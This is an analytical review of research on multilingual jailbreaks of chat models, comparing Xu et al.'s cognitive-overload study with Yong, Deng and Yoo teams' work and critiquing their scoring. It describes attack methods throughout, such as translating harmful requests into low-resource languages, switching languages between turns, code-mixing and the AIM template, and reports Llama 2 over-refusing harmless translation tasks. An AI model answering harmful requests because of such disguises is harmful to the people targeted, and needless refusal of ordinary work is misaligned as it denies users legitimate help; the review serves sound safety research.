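# Nan Xu on multilingual cognitive overload: low-resource languages and language switching

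## What the study asked and how it measured refusal

Multilingual cognitive overload is a weakness in chat models. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, or when a conversation switches from English to another language. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Cognitive Overload* and tested 11 models for the weakness, one of them in 53 languages. They posted the paper as a preprint on 16 November 2023, and the final version came out in June 2024 in *Findings of NAACL 2024*, a companion volume to that year's conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its six authors worked at four American universities. Nan Xu, who led the work, was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

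After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore give chat models further training, called safety alignment, so that they refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks in 2023 disguised the request. In *MasterKey*, for example, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe templates that hide the forbidden question inside a cover story. An attacker who translates the request instead can keep its plain meaning, and needs neither a cover story nor knowledge of how the model works inside.

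Xu and colleagues took their central idea from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller proposed in 1988. The theory holds that people learn less and reason worse when a task requires them to process more information at once than their working memory can hold. Xu and colleagues asked whether a prompt that is hard to process might have a similar effect on a chat model, so that it fails to refuse. Besides foreign languages, they tested two other kinds of overload. Veiled expressions replace the sensitive words in a request with milder ones, and effect-to-cause reasoning sets the request inside a reasoning task about a fictional court case.

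The hypothesis and the name come from the analogy. The experiments count refusals, but they don't measure load or a capacity that load could exceed, so they can show that refusal weakens but not that overload is the reason.

The procedure is simple. The authors took a list of harmful requests in English, translated each one, and sent the translation to a chat model. They then translated the model's reply back into English, a step called back-translation, and searched it for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply with none of the phrases counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of such replies:

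ASR = replies containing no listed refusal phrase ÷ prompts sent

In a second version of the experiment, the harmful request came in the second turn of a conversation, after a harmless exchange in a different language. The scoring stayed the same.

### The prompts

Most of the prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions, including threats, misinformation and cybercrime. On this set, a single reply changes the attack success rate (ASR) by about 0.2 percentage points.

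The other collection, MasterKey, is far smaller, but its exact size is unclear. Deng and colleagues wrote five questions for each of ten kinds of content that chatbot providers restrict, which makes 50. Xu and colleagues describe the collection as 11 scenarios with five questions each, which makes 55, but they name only nine scenarios. Their percentages fit a total of 45, which would be five questions for each of the nine. On the original English questions, ChatGPT has an ASR of 31.1%, which is 14 of 45. The closest possible result with 55 questions is 30.9%, and with 50 questions every percentage would be an even whole number. The other MasterKey percentages in the same chart are also multiples of one forty-fifth.

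Nine scenarios with five questions each make 45 questions. The nine that Xu and colleagues name are the original ten without "creation of inappropriate content", so they probably dropped that category from the experiment and left a wrong count in the text. The error matters little, but with only 45 questions, one reply on MasterKey moves the ASR by 2.2 points, so small differences there deserve little weight.

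### The models and their languages

Ten of the 11 models had openly available weights. The eleventh was ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). The authors used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, to avoid randomness in the replies.

| Family | Models tested | Alignment, as the authors class it | Languages, with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7B, 13B | none | 20 |
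| WizardLM | 7B, 13B | none | 20 |
| Guanaco | 7B, 13B | none | 20 |
| MPT | 7B-instruct, 7B-chat | supervised fine-tuning | 20 |
| Llama 2 | 7B-chat, 13B-chat | human feedback and red teaming | 28 |
| ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | human feedback and red teaming | 53 |

(The figures 7B and 13B give a model's size in billions of parameters. Supervised fine-tuning is training on example answers; red teaming is deliberate attack by testers, whose findings feed back into training.)

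So by the authors' own account, six of the 11 models had no alignment for a jailbreak to bypass. But this label is a poor guide to how the models behaved. In English, Vicuna-13B had an ASR of only 0.8% on AdvBench, while MPT-7B-instruct, which the authors class as aligned, had one of 93.1%. Because MPT-7B-instruct rarely refused even in English, its scores in other languages can reveal very little about whether another language weakens refusal, whereas Vicuna's can.

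Xu and colleagues tried to cover every language that each model supports, far more than earlier studies had covered. The number of languages therefore varies by model. The shortest list has 20 European languages and comes from the training data of LLaMA, the Meta model on which Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco are built. Xu and colleagues also used this list for MPT, although MPT is not built on LLaMA. The list for Llama 2 adds Norwegian, Finnish, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, with simplified and traditional Chinese counted separately. The remaining 25 languages, including Swahili, Welsh, Nepali, Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada, are only on ChatGPT's list.

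This matters for any claim about low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In the first version of the preprint, Xu and colleagues gave Catalan and Slovenian as examples. These are about the lowest-resource languages on the open models' lists. For languages like Gujarati or Kannada, the study has evidence only from OpenAI's models.

### Why word order and not resource level

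Two studies from October 2023, one led by Zheng-Xin Yong and one by Yue Deng, had sorted languages into three resource levels by their share of text. A language was low-resource below 0.1%, mid-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and high-resource above 1%. Yong's team measured the share in public datasets for language research, and Deng's team measured it in the text used to train language models.

Xu and colleagues objected that the amount of text in a language does not determine how well a model handles it. They cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 on machine translations from English of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. As Xu and colleagues read the results, GPT-4 did much better in Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek, all middle-resource languages, than in Mandarin and Japanese, even though those two are high-resource.

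Xu and colleagues argued that word order correctly predicts which languages score better. They calculated the distance between each language's word order and that of English as 0.107 for Indonesian, 0.116 for Ukrainian, 0.119 for Greek, 0.210 for Mandarin and 0.531 for Japanese. Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek, the three languages with the better scores, are also the three closest to English.

For the measure itself they cite Ahmad, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences*. That study started from treebanks, collections of sentences in which linguists have marked which word depends on which. Ahmad and colleagues picked 52 types of dependency, such as an adjective that depends on a noun or an object that depends on a verb, and counted how often the dependent word comes first. Each language then has a list of 52 fractions. The distance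 between languages A and B is the Manhattan distance between their lists, which adds up the differences one by one:

d(A, B) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₅₂ − b₅₂|

Two of the 52 types, with rounded values, are enough to show the calculation. In English, an adjective comes before its noun (1) and an object comes after its verb (0). In Japanese, an adjective comes before its noun (1) and an object comes before its verb (1). The differences are 0 and 1, so their sum is 1 and their average is 0.5. The distances that the two studies report are all below 1, the maximum for such an average, so they are presumably averages of this kind.

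Work by Ahmad and colleagues gave some reason to expect such a number to be useful. They trained parsers, programs that analyse grammar, on English sentences alone and ran them on other languages. Their best parser attached about 81% of words correctly in Norwegian, at a distance of 0.06, and about 36% in Hindi, at 0.40. But those small parsers, trained on one language, were very different from a chat model that has seen text in dozens.

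The measure has problems when applied to 53 languages. Ahmad and colleagues covered 31 languages, leaving out 22 of those on ChatGPT's list, including Greek, Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada. The two studies also give different values for the languages they share. Ahmad and colleagues put Indonesian at 0.17, Ukrainian at 0.13, Chinese at 0.23 and Japanese at 0.49. Xu and colleagues must have done a fresh calculation, but they do not show it.

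Their ranking also has some oddities. Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese fall between simplified and traditional Chinese, which are two ways of writing much the same sentences. Swahili ranks farther from English than Japanese does, although Swahili, like English, puts the verb before its object. The ASR charts plot each language's rank, so small and large differences in distance look the same.

The evidence against resource level is also limited, since it comes from five languages and one exam, tested on a model outside the main group of 11. Other evidence from the same year suggests that resource level does matter. *ChatGPT MT* (2023), a comparison of translation systems, reports that ChatGPT could compete with dedicated translation systems in high-resource languages but not in low-resource ones. On spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, ChatGPT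 scored 48.8 for Indonesian and 18.9 for Gujarati. NLLB, a family of translation models built to cover 200 languages, scored 49.2 and 37.2.

The two measures are also hard to separate in this sample. Xu and colleagues rank Swahili, Nepali, Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada as the five languages farthest from English, and all five have much less text online than Japanese or German. If ASR rises with distance from English, scarce training text could explain the rise as well as word order could.

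### How the scoring can go wrong

The authors translated the replies back into English with a free NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters, because Google's translation service was too expensive. They then searched each reply for 28 phrases, including apologies, stock openings such as "As an AI", and single words such as "illegal" and "unethical". The printed list misspells "I apologize" as "I appologize". If the program had the same misspelling, that entry would not have matched the correct spelling.

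An example shows what such a search can detect and what it misses. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a user asks in Gujarati how the book ends.

- The model declines politely in Gujarati. The translation program turns this into "Forgive me, the last page must stay closed." No listed phrase appears, so the refusal counts as a successful attack.
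- The model misunderstands the question and writes a paragraph about how printers bind books. Again no phrase appears, and the attack counts as a success although the user has learned nothing.
- The model gives the whole ending away and mentions that the murderer ran an illegal casino. The word "illegal" is on the list, so this counts as a refusal.

The third error lowers the ASR, while the first two raise it. The first two are more worrying for this study because they should become more common as the model's command of a language and the translation back into English get worse, which is also when the authors expected ASR to rise. English replies to English prompts need no back-translation, so the baseline is not garbled. Llama 2's results are mostly unaffected too, because it refused in English whatever the language of the prompt, and its refusals reached the phrase search intact. This is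 one reason to be careful when comparing its low ASR with the figures for models that replied in the user's language.

Xu and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix, where they note that an incomplete list of phrases can make an attack look more effective than it is and that some "successful" replies are merely off topic. To avoid these problems, other researchers had used a trained classifier or a stronger language model to judge each reply. Xu and colleagues decided against this because they thought a second model would introduce its own errors, and they left a more accurate measure to future work. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they did not consider the quality of the replies.

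They made one check on the content of the replies. They ran ChatGPT's replies to the Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada prompts through two reward models, which are programs that predict how much people would like a reply. On one of these, from the Open Assistant project, ordinary answers to ordinary questions averaged 4.0 and AdvBench's own samples of harmful answers averaged −3.2. ChatGPT's replies in the three languages averaged between −2.9 and −2.7, close to the harmful samples, and the authors concluded that the attack does draw out harmful content. But unhelpful text, such as a garbled or irrelevant reply, also scores badly, so the check cannot distinguish dangerous answers from useless ones.

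## What happened when the language changed

### Whole requests in another language

When Xu and colleagues sent whole AdvBench requests in another language, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with word-order distance from English for Vicuna, MPT, Guanaco and ChatGPT. WizardLM's ASR was high in every non-English language, while Llama 2's stayed low in all 28 languages.

Xu and co-authors judged the trend by eye from line charts and did not calculate its strength. The models also started from very different ASRs in English: 0.0% for ChatGPT, 3.1% for Vicuna-7B, 5.4% for MPT-7B-chat, 13.8% for Guanaco-13B and 33.3% for Guanaco-7B. MPT-7B-instruct rarely refused anyway, so the useful evidence from the MPT family comes from MPT-7B-chat.

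The charts plot distance from English rather than resource level, so "low-resource languages", a phrase Xu and colleagues use in their introduction, is a less precise summary of what they found. The five most distant languages in the charts for the 20-language models are Slovenian, Czech, German, Dutch and Hungarian, and German is a high-resource language. The most distant languages are also low-resource ones only on ChatGPT's longer list.

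### Llama 2 and the harmless questions

Xu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's low attack success rate in 28 languages to over-refusal rather than successful safety training. They say the model refused so many requests of every kind that it rarely answered a harmful one.

To test this, they took 520 ordinary questions about the world from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and asked each model to translate them into French. They then repeated the task with a one- or two-word phrase from an AdvBench request inserted at the beginning, middle or end of each question. A model can translate such a sentence without helping anyone do harm, so any refusal is a mistake. They scored the replies with the usual phrase search.

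Llama 2 refused considerably more often than the other models, even when the question contained no inserted phrase, and it refused even more often when there was one. The scoring is flawed because "illegal" is on the list of refusal phrases, so a faithful translation of an inserted phrase containing that word counts as a refusal. But every model faced the same insertions, so this flaw does not explain why Llama 2 refused more often than the others.

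The result is good evidence that Llama 2 over-refuses in English, the language of all the instructions in this test, but this is not enough to explain the low ASR. If Llama 2 refused harmless questions in Korean about as often as harmful ones, its low ASR in Korean would be no evidence that it recognises harm in that language. The low ASR would be a real achievement if the model answered the harmless questions and refused only the harmful ones. Xu and colleagues did not compare the two refusal rates.

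### Three OpenAI models in four languages

The authors give exact non-English figures only for OpenAI's models, in the three languages they rank farthest from English. They tested the ChatGPT version from their main experiment and two models that OpenAI released in November 2023, a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview). The table gives the ASR on AdvBench in percent.

| Model | English | Punjabi | Gujarati | Kannada |
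|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.4 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 0.4 | 17.9 | 6.2 | 22.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 2 of 520 requests in English, 32 in Gujarati, 93 in Punjabi and 116 in Kannada. Its Kannada result was much better than that of the oldest model, which failed to refuse 482, but still much worse than its own result in English. For the oldest model, translating requests into Kannada was about as effective as the paper's effect-to-cause attack, which used a fictional court case and had an attack success rate of 88.3%.

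Of the three languages, Kannada is the farthest from English and Punjabi is the nearest. The oldest model's figures follow that order, but the newer models' don't. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst in Punjabi, and GPT-4 Turbo refused much more reliably in Gujarati than in Punjabi. Results from three neighbouring languages cannot overturn a trend across 53, but they suggest that distance from English is a weak guide to how a later model will behave in any one language.

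The baseline is very different for the MasterKey questions, with GPT-4 Turbo failing to refuse 20 of 45 (44.4%) in English. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher ASRs on this collection to more challenging prompts, but it seems likelier that a chatbot can reasonably answer many of them. The sample questions that Deng and colleagues printed include how to win over swing voters in a close election and how to structure the defence of a company accused of pollution. Even the cautious Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 20% in English.

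Deng and colleagues had also checked which of their categories OpenAI's chatbots restricted, and found no restrictions on political campaigning, high-risk government decisions, misleading content or national security. These are four of the nine categories that Xu's team names. At five questions each, they make 20, the same number that GPT-4 Turbo did not refuse. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has published which 20 questions those were. Either way, an ASR of 44.4% in English is a poor measure of how often the model gave harmful help.

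The change in refusals between languages is more informative than the number in any one language. GPT-4 Turbo refused 25 of the 45 MasterKey questions in English, but only 17 in Gujarati, 13 in Kannada and 12 in Punjabi. Refusals became less frequent outside English on both collections, even in the strongest of the three models.

Xu and colleagues tried two simple defences, placing sample refusals before the request and adding a safety instruction, but they report results only for veiled expressions and effect-to-cause reasoning. It is therefore unknown whether a simple defence would have helped when the language changed.

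### Harmful answers or useless ones

A reply that doesn't refuse a request is not necessarily harmful. Xu and colleagues illustrate the attack with part of a Gujarati reply from ChatGPT and an English translation. The reply restates the request in a muddled way, then starts a numbered list whose first step is to understand the requirements. Up to that point, ChatGPT has neither refused nor given the user any useful information.

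This is why the check with the two reward models matters. On the Open Assistant model, ChatGPT's replies in the three languages scored nearly as low as AdvBench's harmful samples, but a useless reply can also score low. The model was probably OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), whose training data include people's choices between rival summaries and between rival chatbot replies. People may reject a reply because it is dangerous, irrelevant or unreadable, and the model gives a single score for all these faults.

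The other reward model, SteamSHP-XL, is even less suited to the purpose. Xu and colleagues reason that both models can distinguish harmful from harmless replies because both were trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences. But according to the documentation for Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a smaller version of the same model, the developers used only its helpfulness data. They also warn users not to rely on SteamSHP to detect toxicity.

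If anything, SteamSHP's scores suggest that ChatGPT's replies in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada were useless. SteamSHP estimates the probability that people would find a reply more helpful than an empty one, and Stanford NLP expects almost all such scores to lie between 0.8 and 1.0. Ordinary answers averaged 1.0 and AdvBench's openly harmful samples 0.9, while ChatGPT's replies in each of the three languages averaged 0.7.

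A better test would have been to also score ChatGPT's replies to harmless questions in Gujarati. If those scores were low too, poor Gujarati would be enough to explain the original low scores. High scores would make the case for real harm much stronger.

### Switching languages between turns

Xu and colleagues placed a harmless exchange before each harmful request. They used a program to pick out a keyword from the request and made the first question "What is" followed by that keyword. They took the answer from Wikipedia rather than from the model, so that a needless refusal in the first turn could not affect the second.

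In the earlier example, a chatbot must not reveal the ending of a detective novel. The user first asks in English what a detective novel is, and an encyclopedia passage appears as the chatbot's answer. The user then asks in Gujarati how the book ends. In the reverse order, the first exchange is in Gujarati and the question about the ending is in English.

The order of the languages made a large difference. When English came first, ASR again rose with the second language's distance from English. When English came last, the models refused most of the harmful requests, and the paper lists Vicuna, MPT-7B-chat and ChatGPT as hard to jailbreak this way. Both orders involve a change of language, so a change alone is not enough to undo refusal, and the language of the harmful request mattered far more.

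Xu and colleagues also claim that a non-English request is more effective after an English exchange than on its own. The text makes this claim about language models in general, but the chart's caption lists only the two Vicuna models, WizardLM-13B and the two Guanaco models, which all come from families they class as having no alignment. ChatGPT is not listed. Its ASR in Kannada was already 92.7% without an opening exchange, which left little room for an increase, but this does not apply to languages closer to English.

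Even for those five models, it is unclear whether the language switch was responsible, because the test compared a two-turn conversation with a single turn. Adding the English exchange changes the language partway through, but it also makes the conversation longer, supplies a passage on the subject of the harmful request, and shows the chatbot answering a related question without objection. Any of these might make a refusal less likely.

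A same-language control would isolate the effect of the switch. The opening question, the Wikipedia passage and the harmful request would all be in Gujarati. If the attack success rate were as high as after an English opening, the switch would have added nothing. Xu and colleagues describe no such control. In every two-turn conversation they describe, one turn is in English and the other is not.

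The runs with English last suggest that an extra turn does little harm where a model refuses firmly, as Vicuna does in English, but it could still matter in a language where the model's refusals are already unreliable. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, in five models, refusals were less frequent when an English exchange came before a non-English request. Its design cannot separate the possible reasons.

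### Mixing languages inside a sentence

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) compared code-switching, or mixing languages within one message or sentence, with other multilingual attacks. They took 315 harmful requests from MultiJail, a collection that Yue Deng's team had translated by hand into nine languages. They used GPT-4o to combine each request's English version and translations into a single text, which contained about eight languages on average.

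For comparison, they sent the same requests in one language at a time. They also tried a "sandwich", which places the request between harmless questions in low-resource languages. They describe this as switching between sentences, but it happens within one message, whereas Xu's team tested switching between turns. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was unsafe, so ASR here does not depend on a list of refusal phrases. The table shows ASR rounded to whole percentages.

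| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Sandwich | Mixed within the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 30 |
| gpt-4o | 14 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16 | 22 | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 47 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18 | 27 | 37 | 39 | 43 |

In five of the six models, mixing languages within a sentence was the most effective attack, followed by the sandwich and then plain Javanese. Its lead over the sandwich ranged from 8 points for gpt-3.5-turbo to less than 1 point, or about three requests, for Qwen. The sandwich also adds questions, so its lead over a plain translation is open to the same doubt as the two-turn result.

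Yoo and colleagues report in their abstract that mixed text has a 46.7% advantage over English, but no gap in their results matches that number. The largest gap is 26 points, for Qwen. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate roughly doubles, from 14% with English to 30% with mixed text.

Claude 3 Sonnet is an exception, with its highest ASR in Korean and a very low one for mixed text. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on these prompts, many of which come from Anthropic's public data. That could explain why its ASRs are low, but not why Korean was four times as effective as mixed text.

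The Korean and Javanese results also help test whether word order or resource level better explains the differences in ASR. Javanese normally puts the verb before its object, as English does, while Korean puts it after. Javanese also has much less text available than Korean, and it had the higher ASR in every model except Claude. Resource level, unlike distance from English word order, predicts that result, although two languages are a small sample.

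Which part of a mixed-language prompt is translated may also matter. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compares two kinds of prompt built from the same 190 harmful behaviours, using Spanish and Chinese. It reports more refusals in three comparisons when the request was translated than when another component, the operation, was. None of these differences passed the study's strict correction for multiple comparisons, so the effect is tentative.

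Yoo and colleagues also counted the replies that contained a refusal phrase, which gives a rough idea of what a count like Xu's would have found on their data. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share of replies with no refusal phrase was 1% in English and 40% in Javanese, while the share that GPT-4o judged unsafe rose only from 15% to 19%. For gpt-4o, the share with no refusal phrase rose from 1% to 33%, and the share judged unsafe rose from 14% to 21%.

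Much of the difference probably comes from replies that neither refuse nor help. GPT-4o rated gpt-3.5-turbo's replies as relevant for 94% of the requests in English but only 68% in Javanese. The judge also has problems. At least 14% of gpt-3.5-turbo's English replies must have contained a refusal phrase and still counted as unsafe, which is surprisingly many. The prompts and model versions also differ from those in the earlier study, so nobody can use these numbers to correct the 92.7% for Kannada. But they make it likely that a good part of that 92.7% consists of replies useless to an attacker.

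## Two studies published weeks earlier: Yong et al. and Deng et al.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) posted *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* on 3 October, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) posted *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* on 10 October. (Yue Deng, its first author, is not the Deng who led *MasterKey*.) The cognitive overload paper came out on 16 November. Xu and colleagues cite the other two as previous work and present their own longer list of languages as an extension of it, though all three papers are often called concurrent.

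### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues tested whether translation alone could get past GPT-4's refusals. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to gpt-4-0613, and translated the replies back into English. People then gave each reply one of three labels. A "bypass" stays on topic and either encourages the harmful aim or offers at least one step towards it. A "reject" is a refusal, including claims not to understand the language. Everything else, such as nonsense or a misreading of the request, is "unclear". Only bypasses count towards the attack success rate (ASR).

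The table gives the results in percent for English and the four low-resource languages.

| Language | Bypass | Reject | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The study is best known for a figure of 79%, which is higher than the rate for any single language. To get it, Yong and colleagues counted a request as successful if it produced a bypass in at least one of the four languages. This represents an attacker who tries each language in turn. With a single try in one of the four, the average success rate was 35%. If the four tries were independent of each other, the chance that at least one works would be

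1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 0.84

so 79% is roughly what repeated attempts at these rates would produce. Repetition does not explain the gap between resource levels, though. The same rule gives only 22% for the four mid-resource languages (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and 11% for the four high-resource ones (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

Yong and colleagues also claim that translation matches or surpasses the best jailbreaks of the time. They mainly compare it with AIM, a role-play template popular online, which had an ASR of 55.8% in English. Zulu alone comes close to that rate, but only the combined figure surpasses it, and that figure is based on four attempts per request, compared with one for AIM.

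The last column of the table is directly relevant to how Xu's team scored replies. Only 4.6% of the Hmong replies were refusals, so a method that counts every non-refusal as a success would give an ASR of about 95%. But the people who read the Hmong replies found that 29% of them helped or encouraged the user. In many of the rest, GPT-4 repeated phrases, translated the request, or named its language. In some, it took a request for a computer script to mean a theatre script.

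Even a bypass may be of little use to an attacker. Yong and colleagues print two examples. The Zulu one only explains that a VPN helps people avoid censorship, and the Scots Gaelic one breaks off early in its first step. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% bypass rate for Scots Gaelic in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they found the full replies generally vacuous or incoherent. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one vague step is enough for a reply to count as a bypass, so the 43% is not a rate of dangerous answers.

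### Their diagnosis, and who is at risk

Yong and colleagues blame unequal safety training data. Developers collect examples of refusal mostly in English, while a model also learns other languages from its general training text. Earlier in 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues had called this kind of failure mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to an area but its safety training does not.

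The experiment does not test this reading of the results, though it is plausible. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages, and Yong and colleagues say in their limitations that they show how the attack works but not why.

They also argue that the gap endangers everyone. Previously, a model's weakness in low-resource languages mainly affected the roughly 1.2 billion people who speak them. Now an English speaker can exploit it with a translation program. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per 1,000 characters.

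They are right that the attack is cheap and easy, but an English speaker might not choose it. Yong and colleagues found that AIM drew more detailed answers in English than translation did in low-resource languages. In September 2023 an English-speaking attacker could have copied AIM from a public website and succeeded about as often as with Zulu. Translation would matter more once OpenAI had blocked the well-known templates.

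### MultiJail and its two scenarios

Deng and colleagues were as interested in ordinary users as in attackers. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613). The share of unsafe replies was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

For the main study they added 300 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The collection, MultiJail, covers three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource ones (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

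Xu and colleagues attribute the 0.1% and 1% thresholds to both October studies, but only Deng and colleagues used them, applying them to each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Yong and colleagues followed a published classification based on how much labelled and unlabelled data exists for each language. The two systems place some languages at different levels. Yong and colleagues rate Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource, while Deng and colleagues rate each one level lower.

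GPT-4 labelled each back-translated reply safe, unsafe or invalid. On the pilot replies, its labels agreed well with human judges' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the main study GPT-4 also judged its own replies, which the pilot had not tested.

In the "unintentional" scenario, a user asks the question in their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, an attacker puts the English AIM template before the translated question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies. The last column uses the same rule as the 79% figure and counts a prompt as successful if it gets an unsafe reply in any of the nine languages.

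| Scenario and model | English | High | Medium | Low | Any of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional, ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 44.8 |
| Unintentional, GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| Intentional, ChatGPT | 72.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 |
| Intentional, GPT-4 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 | 79.0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this ratio depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of replies were unsafe. Swahili had 7.9%, the same as Vietnamese, and Javanese had 8.6%. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would fall to 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's ratio depends less on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average would still be 8.9%, about two and a half times the high-resource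 average.

The results for Thai and Korean, both medium-resource languages, are also hard to explain by word-order distance from English. Thai normally puts the verb before its object, as English does, while Korean puts it after. Yet ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 18.1% of the Thai prompts and only 9.8% of the Korean ones.

In the intentional scenario, the averages over the nine languages are 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. Most of this comes from the AIM template. With the question in English, the rates were already 72.06% and 28.25%, so translating it added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4. Resource level made little difference, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the template dominates the model's behaviour. When they translated the template as well, ChatGPT's average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They think ChatGPT no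 longer fully understood its instructions, which would mean that poor command of a language can also make a model harder to attack.

### Self-Defense, a remedy and its cost

Deng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a method they call Self-Defense, in which a model writes its own safety training data:

1. People write a few English examples, some pairing an unsafe request with a refusal and others pairing an ordinary question with a helpful answer.
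2. The model writes more examples of both kinds.
3. The model translates them into each target language.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the whole collection.

Deng et al. used 50 English pairs, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translations into the nine MultiJail languages brought the total to 500. After fine-tuning on these pairs, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe replies fell from 10.19% to 3.95% in the unintentional scenario and from 80.92% to 60.00% in the intentional one.

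That is a large effect for so little data, at least for ordinary users. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested on the same nine languages, so the result does not show that the protection would extend to other languages. They also don't report a version trained only on English examples, which would have shown whether the translations were necessary.

A smaller experiment casts doubt on the result for the intentional scenario. Deng and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the training data and tested each resulting model on a sample of MultiJail prompts and two multilingual question sets, XNLI and X-CSQA. The table shows the percentage of safe replies in each scenario and the average accuracy on the question sets.

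| Share of safety examples | Safe, unintentional | Safe, intentional | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| 30% | 93.0 | 34.0 | 41.4 |
| 70% | 95.3 | 69.0 | 40.8 |
| 100% | 97.7 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

Against the AIM template, the 30% mixture used in the main test did no better than training with no safety examples. Some of the fall from 80.92% to 60.00% may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind.

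The loss of usefulness is clearest in the bottom row, where accuracy is 11 points lower than in the top row. On XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the version trained only on safety examples scored 23.3%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so the model may have been refusing some questions or answering them in the wrong form. Deng and colleagues suspect their training examples were too curt, since most contained only a refusal and a brief explanation.

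They also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages that several of them had helped to build. It gave fewer unsafe replies than either OpenAI model in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, which its developers had covered in training, but 26% of its replies in Bengali and 30% in Swahili were unsafe. This fits the view that safety training works best in the languages it includes, although SeaLLM-v2 also had more general training in the three languages where it did well.

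### Which numbers can be compared

| | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, plus three open models | ChatGPT and ten open models, plus two newer OpenAI models |
| Languages besides English | 12 | 9 (30 in the pilot) | 19 to 52, depending on the model |
| How they sort languages | published classification of available data | share of Common Crawl | word-order distance from English |
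| Who judges the reply | people | GPT-4 | a search for refusal phrases |
| What counts as success | an on-topic reply that encourages or helps | unsafe content or a direct answer | no listed refusal phrase |
| Language switch between turns | no | no | yes |
| Remedy tested on translated requests | none | fine-tuning | none reported |

Xu and colleagues add far wider coverage, a different hypothesis about which languages are risky, and the only test of switching languages between turns. The October studies have better evidence about what the replies contained, and only Deng and colleagues tested a remedy. Deng and colleagues' human translations are more trustworthy, although this seems to have made little difference. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 10.19% with human translation and 11.15% with machine translation.

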